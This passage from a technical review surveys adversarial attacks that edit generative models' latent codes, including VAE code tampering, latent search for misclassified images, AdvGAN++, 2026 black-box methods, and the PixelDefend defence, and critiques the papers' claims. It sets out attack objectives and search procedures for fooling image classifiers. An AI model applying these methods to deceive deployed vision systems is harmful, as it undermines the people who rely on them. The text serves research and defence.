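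The claim that the attacks are hard to notice is weaker. According to the abstract, the classification probability stays "approximately equal before and after an attack", so someone looking at the decoder's output would notice nothing. The method section instead compares edited faces with unedited faces of the class they were edited into, because the classifier may be more confident about one class than the other. By that test, the independent attack has a gap of 0.19 for smiles, since reconstructed smiles score 0.79 and faces edited into smiles score 0.98. Four of the other gaps are between 0.09 and 0.11, and only one is zero. Under the $L_1$ penalty, the gaps range from 0.00 to 0.20.

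Creswell and colleagues call the edit that adds a smile, on the VAE trained with labels, the "most *stealthy*" of the $L_2$ attacks. By their own test, that edit has a gap of 0.11, while the opposite edit on the same VAE has none. Their choice makes sense only if one compares confidence on the same faces before and after the edit, where it goes from 0.96 to 0.97, but they reject that comparison in their method section. Their remarks on the $L_1$ results fit this reading too. They call the edit that adds a smile stealthier in all three settings, which is true in the before-and-after comparison but false in two of the three by their stated test.

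With 100 test images and no measure of spread, a difference of a few hundredths means little. The larger gaps matter more because, as Creswell and colleagues concede, higher scores could make the attack easier to detect. A single smile with a score of 0.98 would not arouse suspicion, but a receiver who logged the scores of many pictures might notice that smiles with uncertain scores had disappeared. Creswell and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the loss, which directly rewards confidence. The overshoot of a constant vector probably adds to the effect.

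### Looking for the edit in the code

The receiver could also inspect the code before decoding it. If the VAE has learned its prior well, each coordinate of an unedited code follows a standard Gaussian, and about 99.5% of values lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Creswell and colleagues calculated that shifting a coordinate by 1 would put it outside this range 4% of the time, a shift of 2 about 20%, and a shift of 5 about 98%.

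By this criterion, probably only two of the attacks with the $L_2$ penalty would escape detection, and none with the $L_1$ penalty. This weakens the argument for sparse edits, that changing fewer coordinates makes an attack harder to notice. A sparse edit has to move its few coordinates further, as in the example with $(0, 0.75)$, and this check catches large moves.

The check can both flag unedited codes and miss small edits. An unedited code of 200 coordinates has one value outside the range on average, so flagging every code with at least one outlier would flag about 63% of unedited codes. A better check would combine all the coordinates, or many codes, and could find edits too small to show in any single coordinate or code.

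### A visible change

In LatentPoison, Creswell and colleagues want the picture "to be detectably changed". A smile appears or disappears, and anyone who could compare the received picture with the original would see the change. The receiver has no original but must not notice that someone tampered with the code, so the picture has to look like any other output of the decoder. Guo and colleagues therefore misstate the aim when they write that LatentPoison causes incorrect predictions "while preserving visual fidelity to the original inputs".

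The predictions aren't wrong either. When the edit succeeds, the picture shows a smile and the classifier detects one. In the usual adversarial example, the classifier disagrees with a human, but here they agree. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) distinguishes the familiar attack, in which a small change alters the label, from one in which a large change leaves the label as it was, such as when a face changes greatly but the network still recognises the same person. LatentPoison fits neither type, because it makes a significant change and the label correctly changes too. The Type I attack also updates the latent variables of a VAE, so editing the code can produce real classifier errors, but only if the attacker makes that the objective.

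*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples more broadly, as any inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not the attacker started from an input the model handled correctly. One could then call the edited code an adversarial input to the autoencoder, because the output no longer matches the input. But the decoder is working correctly when it turns a code for a smiling face into a smiling face. The failure is in the channel between encoder and decoder, so "tampering" describes it better than "adversarial example".

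### Altering a code and replacing it

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker has an easier way to reach his goal. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of laboring over a subtle sticker. Similarly, an attacker who can change every number in a code can replace the whole code, either by encoding his own image of a smiling face or by replaying a code he recorded earlier. He then needs no learned vector or classifier, and neither the check against the prior nor the confidence gap would expose him, because the replacement is a genuine code.

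Altering the code rather than replacing it is worthwhile only if the rest of the picture matters. A receiver who expects a particular person in a particular room would reject a stranger's smiling face but might accept the same person with a different expression. Using a constant vector also saves the attacker from finding a suitable replacement for each message. Creswell and colleagues show pairs of faces that look alike apart from the smile, but they don't measure how well the edit preserves identity, pose or background.

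Ordinary cryptography stops both methods for digital data. The sender uses the data and a secret key to compute a short tag called a message authentication code. Any change to the data makes the tag stop matching, so the receiver can detect even a subtle edit unless the attacker can forge the tag.

Radio is a more natural setting for additive edits. In an end-to-end autoencoder communication system, the encoder turns a message into a signal, and the decoder recovers the message from what the receiver picks up. An attacker with a transmitter can easily add to the signal but can't easily remove the sender's part, and noise already changes every transmission. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, showed that a well-designed perturbation could raise the rate of wrongly received blocks by orders of magnitude, without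 knowledge of the network, and did more damage than jamming. Classical coding schemes withstood both perturbations and jamming better than autoencoders did. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, use a genetic algorithm to design the attack signal. These attacks garble the message, which is easier than turning it into a different plausible one.

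### Edits that leave the picture close to the original

In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) also edit the code, but they want a picture that still resembles the original and that an outside classifier mislabels. The attacker owns the VAE, edits the code and submits the decoded picture, without intercepting a message.

Their model is JointVAE, a variant of the $\beta$-VAE. A $\beta$-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term in the training loss by a weight $\beta$, to encourage disentanglement, in which each coordinate controls a separate property of the image. JointVAE has both continuous and discrete coordinates. The attack starts with a classifier of the attacker's own, which finds the second most probable class for the picture. From the training set, the attacker knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$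 of that class's codes. A small network looks at the original code $z$ and outputs noise $\eta$, and the attacker decodes the mixture

$$\lambda_{org}\, z + \lambda_{noised}\,(\mu + \eta\,\sigma)$$

with a matching formula for the discrete part. Training pushes the second class's probability up to at least that of the first, and penalises both the pixel distance and the loss of structural similarity between the old picture and the new one. Unlike LatentPoison's constant vector, the edit depends on the code.

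They attacked classifiers hardened by adversarial training and succeeded about 50% of the time on MNIST, 80% on SVHN and 46% on CelebA gender classification. For comparison, they list published results of 10.4%, 20.5% and 59.9% for projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the basic iterative method. They rightly caution that the two kinds of attack aren't comparable, since only PGD has a pixel budget. They also describe the defence as certified, although adversarial training of this kind doesn't prove that a network will withstand every change within the budget.

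Upadhyay and Mukherjee's tests of the mixing weights show a further problem with the MNIST figure. The classifier kept about 70% accuracy when the original code had a weight of 0.6 and the class vector 0.8. Accuracy fell to 50%, which matches the reported success rate, only when the original code had a weight of zero. The original then influences the result only through the noise network and the penalties in training, so the strongest version of the attack is closer to replacing the code than to altering it. It therefore matters what the new digits look like to people, because if a 4 has become a convincing 9, a classifier that answers 9 is right. Upadhyay and Mukherjee print human labels next to sample pictures but give no human verdict for the test set as a whole.

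Upadhyay and Mukherjee cite LatentPoison and call its attack white-box, in contrast to their own black-box attack, but LatentPoison describes its attack differently. Part of the disagreement is about which model is the target. Upadhyay and Mukherjee never use the classifier they attack but have full control of the VAE, whereas LatentPoison attacks the autoencoder itself. They didn't compare the two attacks in an experiment, and no single success rate could rank them because the attacks are meant to have opposite effects on the decoded picture.

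Current attacks on classifiers use the version in which the attacker works on their own models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) starts from a photograph's latent code in Stable Diffusion's VAE and optimises it until the decoded image fools the attacker's own classifier, with the aim of fooling other classifiers too.

### A separate edit for each code

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) returned to the attacker who intercepts and edits the latent code, and called their work the first study of its kind. That claim is wrong for attacks on a VAE's codes in transit, which LatentPoison had demonstrated six years earlier. They cite Kos and colleagues, but not LatentPoison or Upadhyay and Mukherjee. They added a way to measure how much damage an edit of a given size can do, and used it to compare models.

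For each code $z^0$ they search for the edit that spoils the reconstruction the most:

$$\max_{z} \; \|\text{dec}(z) - \text{dec}(z^0)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(z, z^0) \le \varepsilon$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ now applies to the code instead of the pixels. A targeted version moves the reconstruction towards a chosen image. Both the targeted and untargeted versions use up to ten PGD steps, so every code gets its own edit, and neither needs a class label. Lu and Chen assume that the attacker can only observe the decoder's outputs, but their use of PGD requires gradients through the decoder, the same difficulty as in LatentPoison.

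On MNIST, with codes of 10 coordinates, a budget of 1.0 was enough to turn the digits almost entirely black. A code drawn from the prior typically lies about 3 from the origin. Black is an easy target on MNIST because most of each picture is already black, and Lu and Chen show no other targets. A receiver would notice that a black square is wrong, whereas LatentPoison produces a plausible face, which is harder to achieve and more dangerous.

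They then compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders, which output a code directly instead of a distribution over codes. They scored robustness by how well image quality held up as the budget grew. The deterministic models did better throughout, by 11–14% on MNIST but by about 1% or less on CelebA, so the advantage may not matter for realistic images. Stronger disentanglement made a VAE less robust. When they raised its weight from 1 to 50, two of the scores fell by 12% and 14%. This is plausible because disentanglement gives single coordinates clear control over the picture, which an attacker can exploit.

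Adversarial training on codes helped a little. After each ordinary training step, Lu and Chen attacked the codes and trained the decoder to reconstruct the original images from the edited codes. The decoder then resisted edits of about the size used in training, 0.05, but did worse than the ordinary model against much larger edits on one of the two quality measures. Lu and Chen suspect that robust autoencoders generate more uniform pictures. A decoder that gives the same picture for all nearby codes loses some of the smooth variation that makes a VAE useful for generating images.

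## Searching a generator's latent space for misclassified images

Upadhyay and Mukherjee's attacker edits codes in his own VAE to fool someone else's classifier. Latent search, which began three years earlier, has the same setup. The attacker searches the codes of his own generator for a realistic image that an ordinary pixel-input classifier misclassifies. The pixels can change a lot, so the attacker needs some other reason to believe that the image still shows what it is supposed to show.

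### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted to find failures that a classifier might meet in normal use. Ordinary adversarial noise almost never arises by itself, so it reveals little about how the classifier decides. It also has no counterpart in text, because nobody can change a sentence imperceptibly. They trained a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably, on unlabelled data. Since a GAN has no encoder, they added an inverter $I$, a network that estimates which code would produce a given image. The inverter minimises

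$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(z,\, I(G(z)))\big]$$

The first term is small when an image survives the trip to a code and back, and the second when a code survives the trip to an image and back. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Euclidean distance. The natural adversarial example of $x$ is the image made from the nearest code that changes the classifier's prediction:

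$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$$

The search uses no gradients. It starts at $I(x)$ and samples 5,000 random codes in a thin shell around that point, at distances between $r$ and $r + 0.01$. It decodes each code and runs the classifier on the result. If no label differs from the original prediction, the search moves outwards to the next shell. Otherwise it returns the closest code that changed the prediction. A second version begins with a wide radius, shrinks it whenever it finds a successful code, and samples thin shells only at the end. It was about four times as fast and gave similar results.

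Because the search needs only predictions, it also works on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradients. However, it requires a very large number of queries. Against LeNet, a small digit classifier, the average distance to a successful code was 1.61, so the plain version would search about 160 shells and make about 800,000 queries for a single digit. Random sampling in 64 dimensions also tends to miss the direction of the nearest error, so the distances it finds are only upper bounds on the distance to that error.

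On MNIST, a forest of five trees had a test accuracy of 90.45% and an average distance of 1.24. LeNet was 98.71% accurate and needed a larger change than the forest for 78 of 100 digits. Distance also rose with accuracy among three models of textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracies were 62%, 70% and 89%, and their average distances were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend across 80 more digit classifiers, and concluded that the distance could be used to compare classifiers without labelled test data.

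This conclusion can be right even if many of the images aren't errors. The formula only requires the prediction to change, not to be wrong. With a perfect digit classifier, the search would still move outwards until the prediction changed, and it would return, for example, a 4 that had turned into a 9. The more accurate the classifier, the further the search has to go and the more its results resemble this case.

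In some of the published examples, the search seems to have changed the input's true class. To make a classifier output "tower" instead of "church", it sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and changed a tree into a tower. In one entailment example, the premise was that a man walks among large trees, and the original hypothesis, that he is lost in the woods, may or may not be true. The search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the most accurate of the three models changed its prediction from neutral to contradiction, which seems correct.

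Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that images from distant codes can look as if they belong to another class, but said that strong pixel noise has the same effect and that the classifiers concerned were the ones that needed larger changes. Their pilot study with human subjects doesn't settle whether the images kept their original class, because they didn't ask which digit an image showed. They collected 13 responses to each question for 20 digits. The subjects found that 88% of the images made against the forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten. They preferred the method's changes to those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

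The search is more convincing when success doesn't depend on an unstated label. Zhao and colleagues also ran it against Google Translate, as deployed in October 2017, to find English sentences whose German translation dropped a verb. The translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating". This test compares the translation with the actual input, so a change in the sentence's meaning doesn't count as an error.

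The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) likens this method to feature matching because both minimise a distance between internal representations. Another survey, *Security Matters* (2018), describes an attack on a deep generative model's latent representation as a similar idea. The likeness to feature matching is loose, since feature matching moves an image towards another image's features, while latent search stays as close as it can to the image's own code. Zhao and colleagues cite neither feature matching nor the encoder attacks, so nothing suggests that latent search grew out of attacks on VAEs.

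### Images made from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without the original image. Their reasoning was that someone who wants to fool a car can manufacture a new stop sign. It may have a different size and lettering, as long as people recognise it as a stop sign. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and $o(x)$ the label a person would give. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

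$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

This set contains the usual adversarial examples, which limit how much the pixels can change, and many more images. Its definition includes the human label, unlike that of natural adversarial examples, so an image doesn't count if its true class has changed along with the prediction.

To generate candidates, Song and colleagues used an AC-GAN, whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a class label $y$ as well as a code. It comes with an auxiliary classifier $c$ that predicts the class of an image. The attacker chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the victim should output. He draws a random code $z^0$ and then changes $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

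$$-\log f(y_t \mid x) \;+\; \lambda_1 \, \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\, [d_i - \epsilon]_+ \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid x)$$

Here $x = g(z, y_s)$ is the generated image, $d_i$ is the distance that coordinate $i$ of the code has moved from its value in $z^0$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term pushes the victim towards predicting the target class. The second penalises each coordinate that moves more than $\epsilon$. Without this penalty, every run might converge on the same image. The last term encourages images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the source class. After 100 to 500 steps, the attacker checks the victim's prediction and, if the attack has failed, starts again from a new random code. The attacker needs the victim's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

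*AT-GAN* (2019) argues that the auxiliary classifier can't guarantee that an image looks realistic to people. Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in their MNIST experiments, so the classifier had no influence there. Only the class label given to the generator and the closeness to $z^0$ kept a digit in its source class.

For this reason, Song and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label every image. Five workers judged each image, with the option to answer that it showed no valid class, and the majority answer became its label. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

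The attacks targeted networks defended by adversarial training and two networks with certified defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for some share of images, no change within a given pixel budget can alter the label. The table compares the latent search with attacks limited by such a budget.

| Victim | Latent search | Attack within a pixel budget |
|---|---|---|
| Certified network of Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST | 86.6% | at most 35.0% |
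| Certified network of Kolter and Wong, MNIST | 88.8% | at most 5.8% |
| Adversarially trained network, MNIST | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| Adversarially trained network, SVHN | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Adversarially trained network, CelebA gender | 91.1% | 20.5% |

The two columns measure different things. The attack on the certified networks restarts until it has 1,000 misclassified images per class, so the percentage for latent search is the share of those images that people still assigned to the source class. For a pixel attack, it is the share of given images that the attack can turn into errors. Song and colleagues themselves point out that the results aren't directly comparable, and that fooling a certified network in this way doesn't break its proof, which covers only images within the budget. The table does show that neither kind of hardening prevents such errors. (Upadhyay and Mukherjee's comparison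 uses the same three figures for PGD, but apparently with SVHN and CelebA swapped.)

An attacker could also raise the pixel budget. With budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, PGD fooled the two certified networks about as often as the latent search had, but its images were easier to spot. Workers shown an attacked digit next to a real one picked out the PGD digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so people usually noticed the generated digits too.

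The images transferred poorly. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the worker-confirmed images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network. The same architecture with ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and the two certified networks 77.1% and 84.3%. Poor transfer makes the images less useful for black-box attacks, but it supports the workers' labels, since digits halfway between two classes would have confused the other networks as well. Adding pixel noise of up to 0.3 to the generated image improved transfer and cut the better certified network's accuracy to 63.0%. That noise limit is large, since the sign method had already severely reduced the accuracy of ordinary digit classifiers at 0.25.

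Song and colleagues explain why the search succeeds with the argument behind the sign method, except that the small changes add up across the coordinates of the code instead of across pixels. They also argue that when the generator's label and the victim's prediction disagree, the victim is more likely to be the one that is wrong. For random linear maps with independent, bounded weights, they prove an upper limit on how far a small change in the input can move the average output. The limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs, so it is lower for a generator, which turns a few numbers into many pixels, than for a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. These assumptions are strong, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Training makes a network's weights depend on one another, and a generator is meant to turn changes in the code into visible changes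 in the picture.

### Changing named attributes

Other attacks change only named attributes, such as age, hair colour or glasses. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi et al., 2019) used face editors that take a photograph and a list of attribute values, and optimised the values until a classifier made a mistake. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu et al., 2019) also edited an attribute, but then optimised a mixture of the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces. It therefore differs from attacks on a classifier's hidden features. Its targets included face-verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person.

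Wang and colleagues (2020) edited disentangled codes, and Dunn and colleagues (2020) perturbed activations at different layers of a generator. Early layers control coarse properties such as shape and position, and later layers control finer ones. Dunn and colleagues reported that adversarial training against pixel perturbations made classifiers less robust to the coarse changes. In Song and colleagues' results, by contrast, adversarial training failed to protect a network but didn't clearly harm it.

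An attacker who names the attribute being changed can argue that the correct label should stay the same, as long as the attribute has nothing to do with the task.

### Whether the true label survives

A pixel budget limits the size of the attack and also helps keep the label correct, because a picture of a 4 that changes too little for anyone to see is still a 4. A latent search lacks this safeguard. The objection is that a large semantic change may alter the true class, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer and the image is not misclassified.

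Making a face look older shouldn't change the correct answer for a classifier that separates men from women, but it does for one that separates young faces from old ones. Face verification is less clear-cut. A person is the same at 30 and at 60, but a human checker might also fail to match the two photographs, in which case the system's failure is hardly a special weakness of neural networks. The edit must also change only age. An editing model learns from photographs in which attributes occur together, so an older face may also come out with different hair or without make-up. People then have to judge whether the face still looks like a woman's.

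A reshaped digit is harder to judge because only its shape defines its class. Slant and thickness can vary widely without changing the class, but closing the top of an open 4 turns it into a 9. A list of irrelevant attributes cannot settle where one class ends, because a stroke that doesn't affect one digit's class can change another's.

Song and colleagues collected human labels that can be used to test this objection. In the attacks on the certified networks, workers accepted more than 96% of the generated 8s, but only 48.3% of the generated 1s in one experiment and 57.3% in the other. The 1s made up a tenth of the images but almost two fifths of the rejections. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so adding to it or bending it easily turns it into something else. The objection is therefore correct for about half of the 1s and wrong for the great majority of the other digits. The published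 success rates already exclude the images that people rejected.

A majority vote hides some disagreement. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. For a generated face, the vote is also the only standard available, because there is no real person whose sex or age could be checked. Even so, a success rate that includes human labels is much better evidence than one without them. The other two human studies of latent attacks can't replace it, because neither tested whether a picture shows the right thing. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether a digit looked handwritten, and in the 2026 study of *Latent Transfer Attack*, people judged whether a photograph looked modified.

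### On-manifold errors and generalisation

Almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise, so realistic images occupy only a thin region of pixel space. Researchers picture this region as a curved surface and call it the data manifold. Wiyatno and colleagues discuss one explanation of adversarial examples, in which small changes push an image off this surface to places where the classifier had no training data. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies on a generator's model of the surface.

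Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference between a pixel attack and a latent search with data points along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. From a point just below the line, a pixel attack takes the shortest way across, straight up, and lands where no data occur. A latent search finds the nearest realistic point above the line, which lies further away along the curve.

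Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked how errors on the manifold relate to errors on ordinary test images. They approximated the manifold of each class with a generative model trained on that class alone. For an image of class $y$ with code $z$, they searched for the small change to the code that raises the classifier's loss $J$ the most:

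$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; J\big(f(\text{dec}_y(z + \zeta)),\, y\big)$$

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples, and argued that these are failures of generalisation, the ability to handle new data of the same kind as the training data. An on-manifold example is a realistic image of its class, so it could have appeared in the test set. Training on such examples improved test accuracy. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues concluded that robustness to them is separate from generalisation and needn't conflict with accuracy.

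The argument relies on the generator's images being labeled correctly. If the model trained on 4s sometimes produces a 9, the classifier's correct answer counts as an on-manifold error. Stutz and colleagues partly avoided this problem with an artificial dataset of letters in known fonts, where they knew the manifold exactly. Worst-case error and average error should be related, but they aren't the same. A search can find an error in a region that test images hardly ever reach, and correcting it would barely improve test accuracy.

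In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) adapted the usual measures of robustness to latent space, including the distance from an image's code to the nearest error. In each of three case studies, they compared five classifiers, some trained ordinarily and some trained to resist pixel attacks. The classifiers that were more accurate on clean images were also more robust in latent space. They found no positive association between pixel robustness and latent robustness.

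Pixel robustness still had some effect. When a classifier resisted pixel attacks, the smallest change to the latent code that caused a misclassification produced a picture that differed more from the original, both in pixels and to the eye. Buzhinsky and colleagues searched with gradients and found perturbations that looked smaller than those Zhao and colleagues had found by random sampling, which is consistent with random sampling overestimating the distances.

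Five classifiers per case study is a small sample for claiming an association. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, so its effect is hard to separate from that of accuracy. But the result agrees with two earlier findings: Zhao and colleagues found that latent distances rose with accuracy across 80 classifiers, and Song and colleagues easily fooled adversarially trained networks. Together, these results suggest that pixel-based adversarial training isn't enough to make a classifier withstand latent search.

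### A generator fed with the victim's hidden features

A search has to be run again for every image. AdvGAN, a 2018 attack, avoids this by training a generator that takes an image and outputs a perturbation to add to it. After training, each attack takes one pass through the generator. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, August 2019) replaces the generator's image input with random noise $z$ and the target classifier's hidden features $f_l(x)$ from the last convolutional layer. The generator then outputs the whole adversarial image, $x_{adv} = G(z \mid f_l(x))$.

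The loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x_{adv}))\big] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[M_t(x_{adv})\big] \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x - x_{adv}\|_2$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss with a discriminator $D$. In the second, $M_t$ is the probability that the victim model gives to the true class $t$, which the generator is trained to lower. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. The last term keeps the generated image close to the original, so this isn't an unrestricted attack. As in a pixel attack, the image is assumed to keep its original label because it has changed so little.

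The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Victim | Training of the victim | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ordinary | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-32 | fast gradient sign examples | 16.03% | 29.36% |
| ResNet-32 | iterative sign examples | 14.32% | 32.34% |
| ResNet-32 | ensemble adversarial training | 29.47% | 34.74% |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | ordinary | 99.3% | 99.92% |
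| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | iterative sign examples | 13.94% | 43.2% |

AdvGAN left little room for improvement against undefended networks. The gains against defended networks are larger, but those results measure transfer from one version of a network to another. Mangla and colleagues made the images against the undefended network, then tested them on the same architecture after adversarial training. An attacker who trained the generator against the defended network might do much better.

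The comparison also lacks a common scale for the size of the changes. The problem statement sets a limit $\epsilon$, but the training loss only penalizes larger changes. Mangla and colleagues report neither a value for $\epsilon$ nor the average change to the images, so part of the advantage over AdvGAN could come from larger perturbations. They also claim that their attack is more efficient to train and use, but give no times. Once trained, AdvGAN's generator needs only an image, while the new generator needs the victim's features for each new image, so the attacker must keep a copy of at least the layers that compute them.

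The work that introduced latent adversarial training (LAT) found that hidden features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the input. Mangla and colleagues cite this as their premise for AdvGAN++ and infer that features make a better starting point for a generator. This doesn't follow directly, because AdvGAN++ generates a new image from the features and never perturbs the features themselves. The features may help because they summarise what the victim model responds to, but the experiments don't separate this effect from the other differences between AdvGAN and AdvGAN++.

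AdvGAN++ builds on AdvGAN and the research on hidden layers. It shares little with the attacks on VAEs beyond the word "latent", and it cites neither LatentPoison nor the paper by Kos and colleagues, although Guo and colleagues group it with LatentPoison.

Shukla and Banerjee (2023) do refer to LatentPoison in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, to distinguish their GAN attack from it. They set no limit on pixel changes and reported an average success rate of 92.86% for targeted attacks on MNIST. But the classifier they attacked is the GAN's own discriminator, which is trained to assign generated images to the attacker's class, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against a fixed classifier. The title is also misleading, because the loss contains only the classifier's labels and a pixel distance, and no step edits a latent code.

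### Latent search in 2026

In March 2026, *Latent Transfer Attack* edited Stable Diffusion's latent codes while penalizing any pixel change larger than 16/255, which is close to a pixel budget. The attack takes 150 steps. At each step, it randomly resizes and crops the decoded image so that the result survives other classifiers' preprocessing.

With ResNet-50 as the attacker's classifier, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine networks, including ResNet-50, compared with 83.4% for the best competitor. The gain was largest on vision transformers, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's. On ViT-B/16, for example, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best competitor. *Latent Transfer Attack* explains this by proposing that a VAE's decoder turns changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture, and that different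 architectures respond more similarly to these than to fine noise.

The changes are visible. Eight participants judged whether single pictures were original or modified, and took 19.0% of the attacked pictures for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. They took pictures from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, for originals 57.0% of the time, but its average attack success rate was only 51.1%. The changes are also larger than the budget of 16/255 suggests. The reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels corresponds to a typical root-mean-square change of about 20/255, which is more than the budget allows for any single pixel. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already accounts for about 13/255, and this alone made the classifiers err 10.2% of the time. The comparison with pixel attacks that keep strictly to their budget therefore favours the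 latent attack.

Black-box search has meanwhile become far cheaper. AdvFlow, a 2020 attack, uses the victim's answers to adjust a whole distribution of codes instead of sampling shell by shell. In October 2026, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, returned to the setting of Song and colleagues, with a class-conditional generator and a chosen source and target class, but without the victim's gradients. Their method, ATLAS, has 650 queries for each pair of classes. It scores an image by

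$$Z_{\text{target}} - \max_{i \ne \text{target}} Z_i$$

where $Z_i$ is the victim's logit for class $i$. A positive score means that the victim chooses the target class. From the scores it has seen, ATLAS fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every other code and how uncertain that prediction is. It spends some queries along the predicted edge of the region where the victim fails, some inside the region, and some on correcting the model's errors.

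ATLAS found at least one success for all 20 pairs on each of two adversarially trained classifiers, after an average of 83 queries on CIFAR-10 and 162 on ImageNet. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of queries implied by the 2017 shell search, although that search had the different task of finding the nearest error to a given image. BayesOpt reached its first success sooner, after 44 and 102 queries, and then stopped. ATLAS continues after its first success because Gibson and colleagues want a varied collection of failures. It collected 203 failures per pair on CIFAR-10. Two other methods collected more, but one covered less of the latent space and the other produced tight clusters of similar codes.

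Their control experiment bears on the claim that on-manifold errors are ordinary failures of generalisation. Codes drawn uniformly at random, without any search, also produced a success for 85% of the pairs on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. On average, about 11 of the 650 random images (1.7%) were successes. A classifier with a modest rate of ordinary mistakes will therefore look almost defenceless against an attacker who can try a few hundred realistic images and select the ones it misclassifies.

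The collections can also show what a classifier relies on, which was what Zhao and colleagues wanted to learn in 2017. Gibson and colleagues used ATLAS to search for images of stingrays that the ImageNet classifier would call great white sharks. All the examples they display show open ocean, and none show a physical feature of a shark, which suggests that the classifier uses the background as evidence. However, these experiments rely on the class label given to the generator instead of human judgment to decide what an image shows. Some of the counted successes may therefore be images in which the generator failed to draw the source class. That failure can be common, since human judges rejected about half of the 1s generated in the 2018 work.

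## Defences that use generative models, and attempts to harden them

A generator can help an attacker find realistic images that a classifier gets wrong. A defender can also use a generative model to replace each image, before it reaches the classifier, with a similar one that is more typical of the training data. This defence fails if the classifier still outputs the wrong label. Protecting a VAE from encoder attacks is a separate problem, because those attacks target the generative model itself and the defence fails if the reconstruction is wrong.

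### Purifying an image pixel by pixel

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie where training data are rare. (Song and two of his co-authors went on to write the 2018 work on unrestricted adversarial examples.) To estimate how typical an image is, they trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, row by row. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

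$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, which has no latent code. It is related to the latent-space methods only because it is also meant to return an image to the data manifold.

Song and colleagues also used the probabilities to detect attacks. They ranked each incoming image by probability against the $N$ training images and computed $(T+1)/(N+1)$, where $T$ is the number of training images that are no more probable than the incoming one. Adversarial examples tended to score low, but so did images with random noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier was 87% accurate on the noisy images and 0% accurate on images altered by the basic iterative method, so low probability alone can't explain why adversarial examples work.

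To repair an image, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image close to it:

$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

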